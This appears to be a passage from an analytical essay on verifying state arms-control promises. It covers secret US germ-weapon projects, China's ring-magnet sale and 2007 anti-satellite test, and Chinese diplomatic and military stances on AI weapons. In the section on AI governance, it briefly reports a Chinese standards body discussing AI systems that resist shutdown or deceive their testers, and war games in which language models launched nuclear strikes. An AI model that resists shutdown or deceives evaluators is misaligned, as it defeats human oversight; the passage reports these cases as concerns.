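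The treaty's text gives the CIA some support, since a model bomb without a fuse is hardly designed for war. But the State Department's reading would make a better rule for other countries. If a bomb's purpose decides whether it is legal, inspectors have to judge intentions. Biopreparat told some of its staff that their work was defensive, and the army that ran the Soviet programme could have said the same about its bombs. Several American officials admitted to Miller and colleagues that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had run three such projects at once.

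The projects also showed how little one part of the government knew about another. The White House learned of Clear Vision only after work had begun, and the Pentagon never told it about the Nevada factory. No one briefed President Bill Clinton on the projects, though he took a keen interest in germ weapons. One of his former senior officials conceded that somebody should have checked them against the country's treaty promises.

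The government had not previously disclosed any of these projects, even in the annual declarations that the convention's members exchange to reassure each other about this kind of work. The omission is much less serious than the Soviet one, which concealed an arsenal, but a foreign analyst who relied on the American declarations would have missed the activities most likely to cause alarm.

The projects became public because officials, some of whom had doubts about the work, talked to reporters. Congress played a smaller part than it had in 1975. The CIA's spokesman said the agency had briefed the relevant congressional committees on its project, so some legislators may have known for years without telling the public. RFE/RL (2001) reported that the White House acknowledged the research after the story appeared and called it purely defensive. Leonard, by then retired, judged the work "foolish,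 but not illegal". He thought experiments with germs or bombs could be justified, but only if scientists and the public could examine them.

### The protocol Washington refused

The convention had no inspection system, and since 1995 its members had been negotiating a protocol to add one. The draft would have required governments to say where they did defensive research using gene-splicing or the germs most likely to serve as weapons, and to open those sites to international inspectors. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft and withdrew from the negotiations. According to the slides from the University of Maryland, this decision destroyed any chance of verification.

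Administration officials told the Times that the need to keep the projects secret was a significant reason for the refusal. The Ohio laboratory would probably have been open to inspection. Other officials under both Clinton and Bush argued that declarations and inspections would show enemies where the United States was most vulnerable. This was a reasonable concern, since a test showing that a vaccine fails is useful to an attacker. But managed access was meant to protect such secrets, and inspectors could have confirmed that a laboratory held no weapons without learning its test results.

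Washington's refusal should also affect how observers interpret other governments' refusals. A government may turn inspectors away because it has an illegal programme, or because it has a legal one that it considers sensitive or embarrassing. By itself, Russia's refusal to open its military laboratories is only moderate evidence that Russia still has an offensive programme.

Leonard warned that foreigners tend to assume the worst when a secret programme comes to light. But Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, found little protest abroad, although the reports came only weeks after Washington had refused the protocol. The attacks of 11 September, a week after the story, probably help explain this. Russians did express worry about the anthrax plan, according to an Associated Press headline listed by the Acronym Institute (2001). Washington said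 it would propose other ways to improve compliance, but the convention still has no inspectors.

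## China's ring magnet sale of the 1990s and its anti-satellite test of 2007

In 1975 the CIA's leaders could blame a mid-level chemist for keeping a toxin that the president had ordered destroyed. Chinese leaders gave Washington a similar explanation in 1996, after a state-owned company sold Pakistan ring magnets for enriching uranium. In 2007 China destroyed a satellite with a missile while its diplomats were campaigning for a treaty against weapons in space, and its Foreign Ministry would not confirm the test for twelve days. Both times, foreign governments tried to work out who in Beijing had known, but never found out for certain.

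### Five thousand magnets

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is U-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is U-238, which is slightly heavier. An enrichment centrifuge separates the two by spinning uranium gas at very high speed inside a tall, narrow cylinder. The U-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre richer in U-235. Many centrifuges in sequence repeat this step until the uranium is enriched enough for a reactor or a bomb. An ordinary bearing at the top of the cylinder would soon wear out, so a ring-shaped magnet holds the cylinder upright without touching it.

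American intelligence experts believed the magnets in Pakistan were for these bearings, according to Eurasia Review's *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan*. It names the seller as the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation. China agreed in December 1994 to supply 5,000 custom-made magnets for $70,000, Bill Gertz writes for the Hoover Institution. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, found out about a year later. Gertz broke the story in the Washington Times on 5 February 1996, and within days a senator had his report printed in the Congressional Record's *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan* (1996).

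Pakistan's enrichment plant was "unsafeguarded", meaning the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not inspect it to check that its uranium stayed out of weapons. China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. Its negotiators pointed out that ring magnets were not on the treaty's "trigger list" of equipment that members may export only under safeguards. The Americans conceded this but argued that the spirit of the treaty banned anything that would help a country like Pakistan build a bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*. Similar magnets are used in stereos and windscreen wipers, but these fitted Pakistan's centrifuges.

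### What the leaders said they did not know

American law required sanctions if China had "willfully" exported nuclear weapons technology. Secretary of State Warren Christopher concluded that a Chinese state company had sold the magnets but that there was no proof senior officials knew, so he imposed no sanctions. His spokesman, Nicholas Burns, told reporters on 10 May 1996 that senior policymakers in China "have assured us that they were unaware" of the transfer (quoted in the appendix to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing *Proliferation*, 1997). But during the talks, Beijing had refused to confirm or deny the sale. It said only that such a deal, if there had been one, would have been a routine transaction unlikely to interest top officials.

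That was plausible for a $70,000 contract. A witness later told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the magnets were the best example of a grey area that might "not require or desire high-level approval". The word "desire" matters because leaders who wanted to help Pakistan's bomb programme and deny it later would also have left the paperwork to a subsidiary. At a House International Relations Committee hearing, a critic said that Chinese officials had known about the transfer and orchestrated it. Shirley Kan, an analyst who followed the subject for Congress, wrote in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2015) that the government had probably known about its nuclear cooperation with Pakistan, though she did not mean the magnets in particular.

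Christopher's finding is weak evidence of whether China's leaders knew about the sale. The Los Angeles Times called it an open secret that the administration did not want to impose sanctions, since Beijing might have retaliated against American companies. The law also depended on what China's leaders knew, which gave them a strong reason to claim ignorance whether or not it was true. Under international rules, a state's responsibility does not depend on what its senior officials knew.

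### From a pledge to a licensing system

The two governments settled the matter on 11 May 1996, when China pledged not to assist unsafeguarded nuclear facilities anywhere. It also agreed not to sell ring magnets to states without nuclear weapons, but did not admit having done so. The agreement had no enforcement procedure, and the Los Angeles Times noted that Beijing had not kept earlier pledges on missile sales, prison labour and copyright.

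Washington had put some pressure on China by blocking new loans to it from the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, for the three months it took to settle the dispute, according to *Einhorn Statement on Nuclear Cooperation with China*. In April 1997 Robert Einhorn, the State Department official responsible for non-proliferation, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that most of China's troubling exports were conscious decisions by its leaders, such as conventional arms for Iran and support for Pakistan's missile programme. But he thought Beijing could not always control its exporters when it wanted to. Arms and specialised nuclear equipment seemed to need central approval, while dual-use goods often did not.

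The new rules addressed this second problem. In September 1997 China's premier issued regulations on nuclear exports, and in October China joined the Zangger Committee, the group of suppliers that maintains the trigger list. Regulations on dual-use nuclear goods followed in June 1998. Also in 1997, China published its first rules on military exports. Medeiros and Gill (2000), in *Chinese Arms Exports*, judged them a major advance because they specified how a company should apply for a licence and how officials should decide. But the military rules did not list the items they covered. A government reorganisation in March 1998 abolished the agency responsible for arms exports, and two years later Medeiros and Gill were still unsure which body had replaced it.

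Some of the later rules look like concessions timed for summits. China had promised missile export controls in November 2000 but published them only in August 2002, as officials prepared for a meeting between President Bush and President Jiang Zemin that October. It published its rules on biological exports eleven days before the meeting. Whatever the motive, a law is harder to withdraw than a statement, and these laws made ignorance a weaker excuse. In 1994 a company could apparently sell magnets to an enrichment plant without asking senior officials. If a company did the same after June 1998, it had evaded the licensing system, or officials had either approved the sale or chosen not to look.

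### Whether the exports stopped

In October 1996, five months after the pledge, the press reported that China had sold an industrial furnace and high-tech diagnostic equipment to a Pakistani nuclear facility. Burns said the State Department had not concluded that China had broken its promise. Einhorn told the Senate in April 1997 that Beijing appeared to be taking the pledge seriously, although Washington had raised concerns about some activities. In June the director of central intelligence reported to Congress that China had been the "principal supplier" of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the second half of 1996. Both American accounts may have been accurate, because a supplier can help a weapons programme in ways the pledge did not clearly forbid. But the State Department was defending an agreement it had just made, so its reassurance deserves somewhat less weight.

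The intelligence reports became milder over time. In 1998 the American arms control agency found "some contacts" between Chinese entities and Pakistan's weapons programme. By late 2003 the intelligence director wrote only that he could not rule out such contacts. This probably reflects a real improvement, but Pakistan could also have needed less help by then, since American officials had tacitly admitted in 1996 that it could make its own magnets. In February 2004 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency testified that Chinese entities were still involved in nuclear and missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran, in some cases without the Chinese government's knowledge. Kan noted that this implied the government did know in other cases.

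China's arms exports fell by 75 per cent between 1990 and 1998, but Medeiros and Gill attribute most of the fall to buyers who wanted more advanced weapons than China could make. American sanctions are also a poor measure of Chinese behaviour, because they depend partly on what Washington detects and chooses to punish. Kan counts 18 occasions between 2009 and the end of 2014 when the Obama administration sanctioned entities in China for weapons proliferation. By then, the Treasury and State Department had sanctioned some companies repeatedly. The sanctions usually targeted companies, including state-owned ones, rather than the Chinese government. Kan also found that Chinese help had shifted from hardware to technical assistance, which is harder to detect and classify.

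China seems to have kept the nuclear pledge better than its broader promises about missiles, perhaps because officials could check a particular sale against the pledge's wording. China also took advantage of what that wording allowed. In May 2004 it signed a contract for a second power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, just before the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided whether to admit it. The group's rules required a buyer to accept inspections at all its nuclear facilities, which Pakistan did not, but they exempted contracts signed before a supplier joined. The reactor would be under IAEA safeguards, so the contract did not break the 1996 promise.

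### Twelve days in January 2007

China had spent years urging a treaty against weapons in space at the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva, and had repeated the call in its defence white papers from 1998 to 2004. The United States refused to negotiate one. On 11 January 2007, a ballistic missile launched from Xichang, in south-western China, carried a projectile into an ageing Chinese weather satellite, the Fengyun-1C, about 850 kilometres up, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States had destroyed one of its own satellites in a similar way in 1985.

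American officials soon asked Beijing about the test and got no real answer, so the White House made it public on 18 January. *Rogue Warriors?*, by James Mulvenon, collects what Chinese officials said over the following days. On 19 January a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Liu Jianchao, said he had seen only the foreign reports. The Defence Ministry's foreign affairs office said it was "not aware of that test". A general at the Academy of Military Sciences told a party-owned newspaper that destroying a satellite was "just ordinary technology", but insisted that China had carried out no military activities in space. The Chinese ambassador to Australia told the government there that she did not know about the incident and would report back.

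Chinese officials privately confirmed the test to an American diplomat on 20 or 21 January. Liu confirmed it publicly on 23 January and, according to China Daily (2007), added that China "will never participate in" any arms race in outer space. In February the ministry correctly said that the test had not violated any treaty.

The collision produced more than 3,000 fragments large enough to track from the ground. Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation has written that much of the debris would stay in orbit for decades because the satellite had been so high. The debris endangered other satellites, including China's own. Chinese engineers had predicted the amount of debris fairly accurately, according to a presentation summarised by Lewis, Kulacki and Hitchens (2007) in *A Different View of China's ASAT Test* (ASAT is short for anti-satellite). They probably told their superiors that the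 risk to any other satellite would rise by about one per cent. That sounded acceptable to an engineer, but it gave no indication of how foreign governments would react.

### Who had known

Most American specialists concluded that the Foreign Ministry had been left out. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2007) argued that hardly anyone outside the units that ran the test had known about it, except possibly President Hu Jintao. The ministry's behaviour supports the claim that few people knew. Had it known, it would probably have had a statement ready, as Beijing did on the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, when it proposed a summit on abolishing nuclear weapons. Some of the military's own spokesmen also seem to have lacked the facts, since the Defence Ministry issued a denial, and this makes a simple quarrel between diplomats and soldiers less likely.

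Ignorance in the Foreign Ministry is weak evidence that Hu was also unaware, because he chaired the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party commands the PLA. *China's ASAT Test* (Saunders and Lutes, 2007) reports the views of specialists whom the National Defense University in Washington gathered in February 2007. They thought Hu had almost certainly approved the programme, and some thought he had approved each test. One suggested that a small group at the top had authorised the weapon while a separate group of engineers and officers built and tested it, with little contact between the two. Under such a system, the military could test a weapon the leadership wanted at a time when nobody was prepared to explain it.

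Mulvenon thought Hu might have known nothing, known about the programme but not the date, or known about the test and misjudged the reaction. He found the second explanation the most plausible and proposed checking it by seeing whether the officers responsible were punished. If they were not, the leadership had probably accepted what they did. General Chen Bingde headed the PLA's General Armaments Department, which had almost certainly conducted the test, and that September he became chief of the General Staff. His promotion makes it hard to believe that the army had defied Hu, although a leader might also avoid punishing officers for a popular success.

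Gregory Kulacki and Jeffrey Lewis, two American researchers, discussed the test with Chinese people who knew the programme. By their account, the work began in earnest in the early 1980s and was short of money until NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, after which Beijing raised military spending generally. They said the test took place when the technology was ready, and that some of their contacts regarded it as a policy failure. Chinese insiders had an interest in describing a threatening weapon as an engineering project that went ahead before the diplomats were prepared, and outsiders cannot check their accounts. But the story does explain the disorder of that January, and it resembles Allison's description of organisations following their own routines.

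Beijing may instead have planned the confusion. Some observers thought China meant the test to force Washington into treaty talks. Others saw it as a warning that American satellites would be at risk in a war over Taiwan, in which uncertainty about China's abilities might deter Washington. China had also dropped its usual language against weapons in space from its December 2006 defence white paper. Some took this as a sign of coordination, but the paper's coordinator said a separate 2005 paper on arms control had already covered the subject.

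The treaty theory is weak, because a government using a missile to demand negotiations would have announced its demand. Both Mulvenon and the Jamestown Foundation's *Motives and Implications Behind China's ASAT Test* made this objection, and most specialists in Washington agreed. Deliberate ambiguity is harder to rule out, but it does not fit with an ambassador's promise to find out what had happened. A spokesman trying to keep foreigners guessing could have declined to comment. Most likely, the leadership approved the weapon and nobody prepared the diplomats for its success.

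The United States may have contributed to the surprise. It had detected earlier tests of the same system that failed to hit a satellite, and had not protested. One specialist at the meeting thought complaints at that stage might have forced Chinese leaders outside the programme to consider its drawbacks. Stephen Hadley, President Bush's national security adviser, said the protests in January would ensure that the issue "will now get ventilated at the highest levels in China". The British and American protest in Moscow in May 1990 had likewise prompted Gorbachev to ask for the account that Zaikov sent him. A foreign government that suspects one agency is acting without the others' knowledge has good reason to complain early, before the work becomes hard to reverse.

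### A treaty that would not have stopped the missile

In March 2007 Premier Wen Jiabao said that China's position had not changed and called for a treaty on the peaceful use of space. In February 2008 China and Russia submitted a draft in Geneva that would have banned placing weapons in orbit and using or threatening force against objects in space. The draft defined force as hostile action and left verification to a possible later protocol. Governments could still have developed, tested and stockpiled missiles that attack satellites from the ground, and China's destruction of its own weather satellite would probably not have counted as hostile.

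The draft would therefore have restricted the space-based missile defences that China feared from the United States, but not the weapon that the PLA had just tested. On this reading, the diplomats and the army had compatible goals, even if the diplomats had not known about the missile. Liu's promise to stay out of any arms race is much harder to reconcile with the test than the draft is. Washington rejected the draft, partly because it did not cover ground-based weapons. The United States was inconsistent too, since a week after the draft appeared an American warship shot down a failing American spy satellite, though it was low enough for most of its debris to burn up quickly.

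China continued testing. On 11 January 2010, exactly three years after the satellite's destruction, and again in January 2013, it launched interceptors at ballistic missile targets. Officials described both as missile defence tests, but Weeden thinks the first used the anti-satellite system and the second may have. On 13 May 2013 China launched a rocket to a much greater height. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2014), the Chinese Academy of Sciences called it a research mission, while unofficial American government sources said it was an anti-satellite weapon. A Carnegie Endowment study (2014) described it as "almost certainly" a new weapon of that kind. In June 2014 China and Russia submitted a revised treaty, and in July China conducted another test that the United States identified as anti-satellite.

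None of these tests destroyed a satellite, and an opinion article in SpaceNews argued that China had thereby avoided the outcry over debris while keeping the weapon. The official explanations had also improved. They were hard to disprove, like the Soviet claim that the Krasnoyarsk radar would track satellites, because a missile defence test and an anti-satellite test can use much the same rocket.

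Beijing had more reason to tighten its export controls than to give up the missile. The magnet sale had earned 70,000 dollars, while the dispute over it held up loans and threatened trade. Leaders who wanted good relations with Washington also gained from controlling companies that could embarrass them. The missile could threaten the satellites that American forces would need near Taiwan, and most of the specialists Saunders and Lutes consulted thought China was facing fairly minor consequences for it. A better-informed Foreign Ministry might have persuaded the army to choose a lower orbit or a different target, but it would probably not have ended the programme.

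China's military has not destroyed a satellite since 2007, but its diplomats have declined to promise that it won't do so again. In December 2022, they voted against a UN General Assembly resolution that called on governments to stop destructive tests of this kind.

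## China's diplomats and its military on AI, 2016 to 2026

China's diplomats have declined to promise that China will never destroy another satellite, but they have made promises about artificial intelligence much more readily. Since 2016 they have told other governments that China would support a ban on using autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Over the same decade the PLA made AI central to its plans for future wars and turned down American requests to discuss the dangers. Much of the apparent contradiction disappears on a close reading of what the diplomats promised, but the PLA's refusal to discuss the dangers remains.

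### One leader, two chains of command

The Foreign Ministry belongs to the government, which the premier, Li Qiang, runs from day to day. The PLA belongs to the Communist Party and takes orders from the Central Military Commission. Neither the ministry nor the PLA can give the other instructions. Both chains of command lead to Xi Jinping, who is president of the country, general secretary of the Party and chairman of the commission. The Defence Ministry is formally part of the government, but it commands no troops and mostly handles the military's relations with foreigners and the press.

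Under the Vienna Convention, a Chinese foreign minister can bind the whole state by treaty, including the PLA. But the ministry may not know what the PLA is doing, as its twelve-day delay in confirming the 2007 anti-satellite test suggested. Xi, unlike the foreign minister, can order the PLA to keep a promise. He can also decide that the PLA need not keep it, as Brezhnev did for the Soviet military when the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons.

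### Ranking what Chinese officials say

Foreign analysts often weigh a Chinese statement by the rank of whoever issued it. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013), a study for the National Defense University in Washington, described three parallel hierarchies. Leaders' statements rise from provincial officials through ministers and Politburo members to the general secretary, the president and the premier. Foreign Ministry statements rise from remarks at press briefings to statements in the ministry's name, then to statements in the name of the whole government. In the press, only the People's Daily speaks for the Party's Central Committee, and only in certain formats, such as editorials and articles by an unnamed "commentator". Its signed articles do not speak for the regime.

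Military statements have a similar order of authority, with those by the Central Military Commission's chairman and vice-chairmen at the top. The army's newspaper, PLA Daily, also publishes editorials and commentator articles, but Godwin and Miller put these "a step or more removed" from the authority of the People's Daily.

The ranking was built to predict when Beijing would use force, and it works well on its main example, the 1979 invasion of Vietnam. In July 1978, local officials in two Chinese border regions protested about incidents on the frontier with Vietnam. By late October the Foreign Ministry was protesting in its own name. On 25 December a People's Daily editorial warned that Hanoi had "gone far enough". On 17 February 1979 a statement in the government's name announced a counterattack, and the PLA invaded the same day.

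AI promises are a different kind of statement, and the ranking can mislead anyone who expects too much of it. It shows how firmly the leadership stands behind a statement, but leaders can stand firmly behind a false one. The Soviet denial of August 1990 came from a foreign minister, after officials had settled the text in a Politburo member's office, and would have ranked near the top of any such list.

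### Generals on television

Rank also helps readers judge remarks by the PLA officers who threaten China's neighbours on television. Foreign journalists often quote these officers as the voice of the army. In China Brief (2013), Andrew Chubb, who studies Chinese foreign policy, examined the careers of the best known and found that none had been near the top of a chain of command. Major General Luo Yuan, who proposed making the disputed Diaoyu islands a military target range, had spent most of his career at a military research academy. Senior Colonel Dai Xu had been a political officer and a reporter for an air force magazine. Rear Admiral Zhang Zhaozhong, who boasted that he could send fishing boats loaded with explosives against American stealth destroyers, was a professor of military equipment. Chubb concluded that their remarks were propaganda, and that foreigners should not read them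 as statements of intent or signs of a split in the regime.

His evidence varies in strength. All three men said that they followed Party or military discipline, but a Chinese officer would say that in any case. Luo's statement that his role as a "rational hawk" had to be "designed properly at the highest level" is more specific, and Luo's behaviour is better evidence still. When the PLA banned its staff from online debate in 2010, he immediately gave up his popular blogs, and he opened a microblog account only in 2013, after the army had relaxed the rule. But a recently retired deputy commander of a military region complained in 2013 that such pundits had interfered with high-level decisions, so if the hawks were following a script, some senior officers disliked it.

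A PLA officer who predicts in a newspaper that machines will soon do the fighting may be describing a plan, trying to worry the Americans, or trying to alert his own colleagues. An officer who publicly expresses concern about losing control of AI may also be addressing more than one audience.

### Five traits at once

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. China gave it position papers in 2016 and 2018 that supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons but not on developing them, according to Gregory Allen's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (2022), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

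A ban on using a weapon still allows an army to design, test and stockpile it. Other governments could not find out whether the army was keeping its promise until a war had begun, and perhaps not even then. China's 2008 draft treaty on weapons in space had a similar gap, because it did not prohibit the missile that the PLA had just tested.

In 2022 China defined an unacceptable weapon as one with five traits: it is lethal, it is so autonomous that nobody can intervene, nobody can terminate it once it has started, its effects are indiscriminate, and it evolves in ways that nobody controls. China would ban only a weapon that has all five. Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, sets out this definition in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Mako finds that China's position had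 not changed by the end of the 2025 sessions.

China's ban would not apply to a drone that searches a street and kills anyone its software identifies as a soldier, without asking its operator, if the operator can call it back. Such a drone lacks two of the five traits a banned weapon must have. Even a drone that nobody could recall would escape the ban if its software stayed the same after launch. An army would lose nothing by giving up weapons with all five traits, since few commanders would want a weapon that endangers their own troops as much as the enemy.

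For every other autonomous weapon, China proposes regulation and "appropriate" human involvement. Mako thinks this better fits a system that a person supervises and can interrupt than one in which a person approves each attack. This position is legitimate, and other governments with large arms programmes also want to keep some room for autonomy. But someone who hears only that China wants human control would probably imagine something stricter.

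Chinese diplomats have sometimes encouraged that impression. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that countries must ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur". The drone in the street would clearly violate that principle, though the 2022 paper would permit it with suitable supervision. The same ministry produced both the speech, which was for the whole world, and the paper, which was for arms negotiators, and the army had nothing to do with the difference between them. The paper is the better guide to what Beijing would sign, because its drafters knew that other governments would examine every word.

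### From Geneva to Xi's speech

In April 2025 the Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave a fuller account of China's views on military AI in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a reply to a UN resolution on the subject. The ministry wrote that people must always bear final responsibility and that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control", but it did not specify which systems are relevant or what control involves. It also called on all countries, especially major ones, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, and recommended dialogue to avoid misunderstandings.

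That October, Chinese diplomats told the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament that they supported a binding treaty on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature", meaning after governments had agreed on definitions and scope. The Geneva group had been trying to reach that agreement for years. On 6 November, 156 states in the committee voted for a resolution urging the group to finish its work on the elements of a possible agreement. China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against. Either abstaining or voting in favour would have been consistent with China's stated position. Mako expects no significant change in Beijing's stance.

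On 27 November 2025, the information office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published a white paper on arms control, which carries more authority than a ministry's submission. In the white paper, the government called for keeping weapon systems under human control and repeated its commitment to avoid an AI arms race, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. The government also recommended quality control and plans for responding to risks, which any army would want for its own equipment.

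Xi himself addressed the subject when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Speaking about AI in general, he called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to ensure that AI stays "always under human control". He had already agreed with an American president that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which is his narrowest and clearest commitment on the subject.

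Over these four years, the speakers rose in rank from negotiators to the cabinet and then to Xi, and the wording became less precise. Xi's sentence shows that human control is Party policy in some sense, and a Chinese official could not now openly oppose it. Only the 2022 paper gives any idea of which weapons that policy would rule out.

### Who is missing from the list

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* collects such statements in one place. It is published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, and was updated on 13 October 2026. Besides Xi and Zhang Jun, the list quotes the premier, a vice-premier, the Foreign Ministry, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, China's AI safety institute and several scholars. One of the more striking entries, from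 the standards committee, discusses AI systems that resist being shut down or deceive their testers.

The list contains no statement from the PLA, the Central Military Commission as a body, the Defence Ministry, the intelligence and police ministries or the arms industry. It does include remarks by Xi, who chairs the commission, but he was addressing a civilian conference. MIRI was looking for encouraging remarks and has a reason to show that an agreement with Beijing is possible, so the omission suggests that military statements of this kind are rare or hard to find. At least one does exist, which the army's newspaper had published in January 2025.

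### The talks the PLA refused

Before he joined CSIS, Allen was director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office that promoted military AI. He disclosed in 2022 that while he worked there, the Department of Defense had twice asked the Chinese military to discuss reducing the risks of AI. The Chinese military refused both times to put the subject on the agenda. The exchanges were unclassified, but the American government had never mentioned them in public.

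Allen worried that a Chinese early-warning system using AI might mistakenly report an American surprise attack, and that Beijing might respond with what it believed was a counterattack. A commission on AI created by the US Congress had recommended in March 2021 that the two militaries discuss such dangers. Some in China appeared to want the same thing. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, had written in the New York Times in 2020 that the two countries would need more rules on AI, and in 2021 a Party-owned newspaper praised China for urging the UN to regulate military AI.

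Allen's account is good evidence that the refusals took place. It comes from one participant, on the side that looks better in it, but he made a specific claim about formal exchanges that both governments have records of, so it would have been foolish to invent.

The PLA's reasons are harder to judge. An army that planned to let machines decide whom to kill would refuse such talks, but so might one that was behind its rival, did not want to reveal how far, and saw little benefit in helping the Americans understand its systems. The PLA also tends to withhold contact for unrelated reasons. Godwin and Miller describe a telephone line that the two defence establishments set up in 2008, which requires one side to propose a time and topic and the other to agree. Beijing cut the line after an American arms sale to Taiwan that October, and again after another in January 2010. The refusals to discuss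 AI are therefore only weak evidence of what the PLA plans to do with it.

The refusals are stronger evidence about the value of the Foreign Ministry's calls for dialogue. The ministry recommended international discussion of military AI in 2021 and again in 2025, but China's military would not discuss it with the country whose forces it is most likely to face. Allen argued that China was earning a good reputation from its diplomats' appeals without taking part in the dialogue itself. His example was Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist who had cited those appeals in a book as an encouraging sign. Wooldridge could not have known about the refusals, because neither government had made them public.

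### What PLA researchers write about

A larger body of evidence comes from the PLA's own researchers. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American think tank RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries published between January 2024 and July 2025. They chose 16 journals that the PLA publishes or that its researchers often write for, and searched PLA Daily and state television by keyword.

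Most of the research was about improving "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. A smaller part dealt with logistics. The PLA writers worried that they had too little real combat data, that officers did not understand AI well enough, that an enemy could feed false signals to their systems, and that the software might generate false information. Wang and colleagues found little about AI acting outside human control or causing a crisis to escalate.

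The study offers three possible reasons. PLA researchers may not be interested in these dangers or appreciate them. They may discuss them only in classified or internal journals. Or the PLA may think that civilian specialists are already dealing with them. The study cannot determine which is right, and each would mean something different for a foreign government. If PLA writers are uninterested, talks could teach them about the dangers. If they are discussing the dangers in secret, the PLA may be better prepared than it appears.

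The 16 journals include *Tactical Missile Technology*, *Control Theory and Applications* and *Computer Engineering and Science*, whose contributors would rarely write about escalation in any country. Wang and colleagues did not compare them with similar American journals, which might have mentioned escalation nearly as rarely. They could often read only an abstract, and could not reliably tell influential articles from obscure ones. PLA Daily's silence on escalation is more telling because officers do write about strategy there, although a newspaper has its own reasons to leave out awkward subjects.

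The literature also contains some concern about escalation, most of it about the United States. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warned in 2024 that once "an individual hegemonic country" had deployed autonomous weapons widely, it would find military intervention easier. In February 2025 an official PLA social media account attacked Google for relaxing its rules on military uses of AI, and accused the United States of risking opening a Pandora's box.

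The PLA writers' views on who makes the decision are closer to the diplomats' than one might expect. They generally assume that software will produce options and an officer will choose among them. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that an AI model cannot take responsibility for an action, so its users must understand its limits and settle in advance who is accountable. The PLA writers also propose more AI training for officers and displays that make the options easier to judge. These measures would be unnecessary if the PLA meant to remove commanders from the process.

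Other writers want machines to do more. Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan military district has described intelligent combat systems that can achieve "instant kills" by shortening the time between observing an enemy and acting. As that time shrinks, human approval means less. The PLA has also complained for years that many of its officers struggle to judge a situation or make decisions independently, and Wang and colleagues expect it to consider using advanced AI to make up for this. Such officers may formally keep the final decision but in practice accept whatever the AI proposes. However, the Party has always insisted on commanding the army, which gives it a strong political reason not to hand that power to software.

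### Two articles in PLA Daily

On 21 January 2025, PLA Daily printed *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), a full-page article on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Rong and Hu teach at the PLA's National Defense University, which trains its most senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system.

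Rong and Hu expected AGI to change war more than earlier technologies had, and thought it could make war more likely in several ways. Better predictions might make leaders overconfident. If AGI favoured the attacker, each side would be tempted to strike first. They cited war games in which language models had launched nuclear attacks. They also described a dilemma over control of the weapons. AGI will deter an enemy much less if people keep the authority to fire, but giving AGI that authority would leave human lives to machines. They asked whether humans could control something more intelligent than themselves, and concluded that because people may misuse AI in moments of passion, "it must remain subject to human control."

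This article falls within the period Wang and colleagues studied, so it is an exception to their finding about uncontrolled AI, but it does not overturn that finding. A signed article on page 7 of PLA Daily has little authority in Godwin and Miller's ranking. The person who translated the article into English found no visible follow-up and noted that PLA writing moved on to practical questions such as procurement and the use of the Chinese model DeepSeek. Rong and Hu ended by telling readers to learn to work with AGI and guard against an enemy's surprise attack with it. In an afterword, the newspaper's editor added that nobody can stop the technology from developing.

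The newspaper's commentary in April 2026, after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, was more typical. It argued that AI had for the first time played a part in a whole military operation, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning strikes and assessing the damage. It said that AI-driven warfare had reached a turning point and that the PLA had to speed up its own use of AI to gain the advantage, Liu reported in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, for the South China Morning Post. The commentary also recommended AI for "active early warning", to track an enemy in real time and predict its intentions. Such a system could make the mistake that Allen had feared, and the PLA had refused to discuss that risk.

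A month earlier, in March 2026, the Defence Ministry had warned foreign audiences about American use of military AI, whereas the commentary told Chinese officers that the Americans had shown how useful AI was and that China must catch up. The ministry's warning deserves little weight as evidence of Chinese restraint, because criticising a rival does not commit China to anything. The commentary deserves somewhat more weight, since its author wanted officers to act on it.

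### What the arms industry demonstrates

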